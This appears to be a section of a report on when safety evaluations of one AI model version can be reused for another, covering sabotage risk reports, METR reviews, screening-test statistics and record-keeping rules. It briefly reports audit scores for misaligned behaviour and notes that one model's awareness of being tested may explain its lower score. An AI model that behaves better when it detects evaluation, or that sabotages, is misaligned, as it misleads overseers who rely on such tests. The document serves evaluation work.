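Published assessments from 2025 and 2026 combine new tests with arguments based on old ones. In its summer 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company extended this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Stating the scope in advance lets readers check whether a later model falls within it.

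Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with earlier models on AECI, an average over many benchmarks. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the earlier trend, while Mythos Preview, released before it, scored 5.8 points above, so Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 didn't advance the frontier. The scores are reasonable evidence about general capability, but an average can hide a jump in one dangerous category.

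METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. The report also relied on internal test suites and monitoring but only summarised their results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In other cases, Anthropic ran the same test on each related model. It gave an automated alignment audit to four models that went through post-training together. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Shared training therefore didn't guarantee equal results. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its lower score.

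The snapshot tested before release may not be the one customers get. In the UK AI Security Institute's two rounds of tests on Mythos Preview, only the newer snapshot solved the Cooling Tower simulation, so anyone relying on the first round would have had an outdated answer. An outside evaluator may also need the developer to confirm facts it can't observe. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

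### Showing that two versions are similar

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki says the EU Code lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to an earlier model that already complies. That judgment is based partly on comparable benchmark performance. METR's template for companies that follow the Code has headings for "safely derived models" and for reassessment after material changes.

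Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that two models are comparable, since small tests rarely detect one. In the single-trial comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, the 1.4-point gain wasn't significant, but its one-sided 95 percent upper limit was 3.7 points.

To show that a new version is at most 2 points more capable, the developer needs that upper limit to be below 2 points. If the versions are equally capable and 9.4 percent of items change between right and wrong, as in that comparison, the developer needs about 1,450 shared items for an 80 percent chance of showing this. The 2-point margin has to come from a judgement about risk made before the test.

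### Screening first

Evaluators who screen updates run a quick test on every one and a more extensive test on the few that need it. The November 2025 version of Anthropic's policy followed this order, with preliminary testing, then comprehensive evaluation, then a decision about capability.

The alert level of the screening test should be lower than the level that would cause concern. Suppose a 30 percent pass rate on a set of tasks would be worrying, and the screening test has 100 independent trials on different items. The table shows how often the result leads to a full test:

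| True pass rate | Alert at 20 successes | Alert at 30 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 20% | 54% | 1% |
| 30% | 99% | 54% |

With the alert at 30, the screening test misses a worrying model 46 percent of the time. Lowering the alert to 20 cuts the miss rate to about 1 percent, but about half the models whose true rate is 20 percent then need a full test. The miss rate also depends on the number of trials. With only 20 trials and an alert at four successes, it is 11 percent at a true pass rate of 30 percent.

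These figures account only for chance. A screening test can also be systematically too hard or too short. If a small token budget lowers the worrying model's pass rate from 30 to 15 percent, 100 trials with an alert at 20 passes will miss it 89 percent of the time. Running 1,000 trials with an alert at 200 would make a miss almost certain, because the measured pass rate would vary less around 15 percent. Newer models often gain more from large budgets, so a test that was long enough for the old version can be too short for the new one.

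Each category also needs its own alert. If the 100 trials are split equally among ten categories and the success rate in one jumps from 0 to 30 percent, the overall score rises by only 3 percentage points. An alert for any success in that category would detect the jump 97 percent of the time, but it would miss a rise to 5 percent 60 percent of the time.

### What a pass can show

How reassuring a pass is depends on the miss rate and on how likely the update was to be dangerous in the first place. Let *q* be the probability, before screening, that the new version has crossed the level of concern. Let *m* be the miss rate and *f* the probability that a safe version sets off the alert. After a pass, the probability that the version has crossed the level is

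$$P(\text{crossed}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{qm}{qm+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

With a false-alert rate of 10 percent, this gives:

| Miss rate | If *q* was 10% | If *q* was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |

A screening test with a 20 percent miss rate may be good enough for a minor update to a model far below the threshold, but not for a major update to a model that was already close to it. Faster progress makes a missed crossing more likely, because each new version is more likely to have crossed the threshold since the last full test.

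Testers seldom know the miss rate well. They can measure it directly by running the screening test on models that a full assessment has already found to exceed the threshold. If the test catches ten out of ten such models, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, by the zero-event formula used earlier for pass rates. Showing that it is below 5 percent takes 59 models without a miss. Few developers will have that many, and results on these older models may not predict how well the test works on a new one. A developer can partly make up for this by running full assessments on a few randomly chosen updates that passed the screening.

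The developer should also compare each update with the last fully tested version. Three updates that each double effective compute increase it eightfold in total, but none of them reaches a fourfold threshold for retesting if the developer compares each one only with the version before it.

### Records that make a result reusable

A later reader can decide whether an old result still applies only if the record identifies exactly what the evaluator tested. The failures described in earlier sections suggest what the record should contain:

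| Record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot, provider and endpoint, and whether customers received that snapshot | Whether the result covers the model in use |
| Start and end time of every trial | Which trials came before an update or during a fault |
| Harness version, system prompt and tools | Whether a changed score could come from the setup |
| Limits on tokens, time and cost, and the reasoning effort | Whether failures could come from too small a budget |
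| Every trial, with raw output, errors and retries | Whether a different scoring rule changes the result |
| Stopping rule, trials per category and each item's chance of selection | Whether the interval and the weights are right |
| The trigger for the test and the alert level, with the date of each decision | Whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results |

Dates also matter for reports and safety frameworks. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has versions dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed both and added an appendix on how its two reviews differ, so readers can tell which conclusions apply to which version. The EU Code requires a changelog, a version number and a date whenever a developer updates its safety framework. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reason for it, but DLA Piper (2025)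 notes that the law doesn't define "material".

The law firm Steptoe lists what an SB 53 report must summarise, including risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and notes that developers may redact trade secrets. The list doesn't include the number of trials in each category. Without that number, a reader who sees that a new version showed no dangerous capability in some category can't tell whether it failed 30 trials or 3,000, and so whether the upper bound on its pass rate is 10 percent or 0.1 percent.
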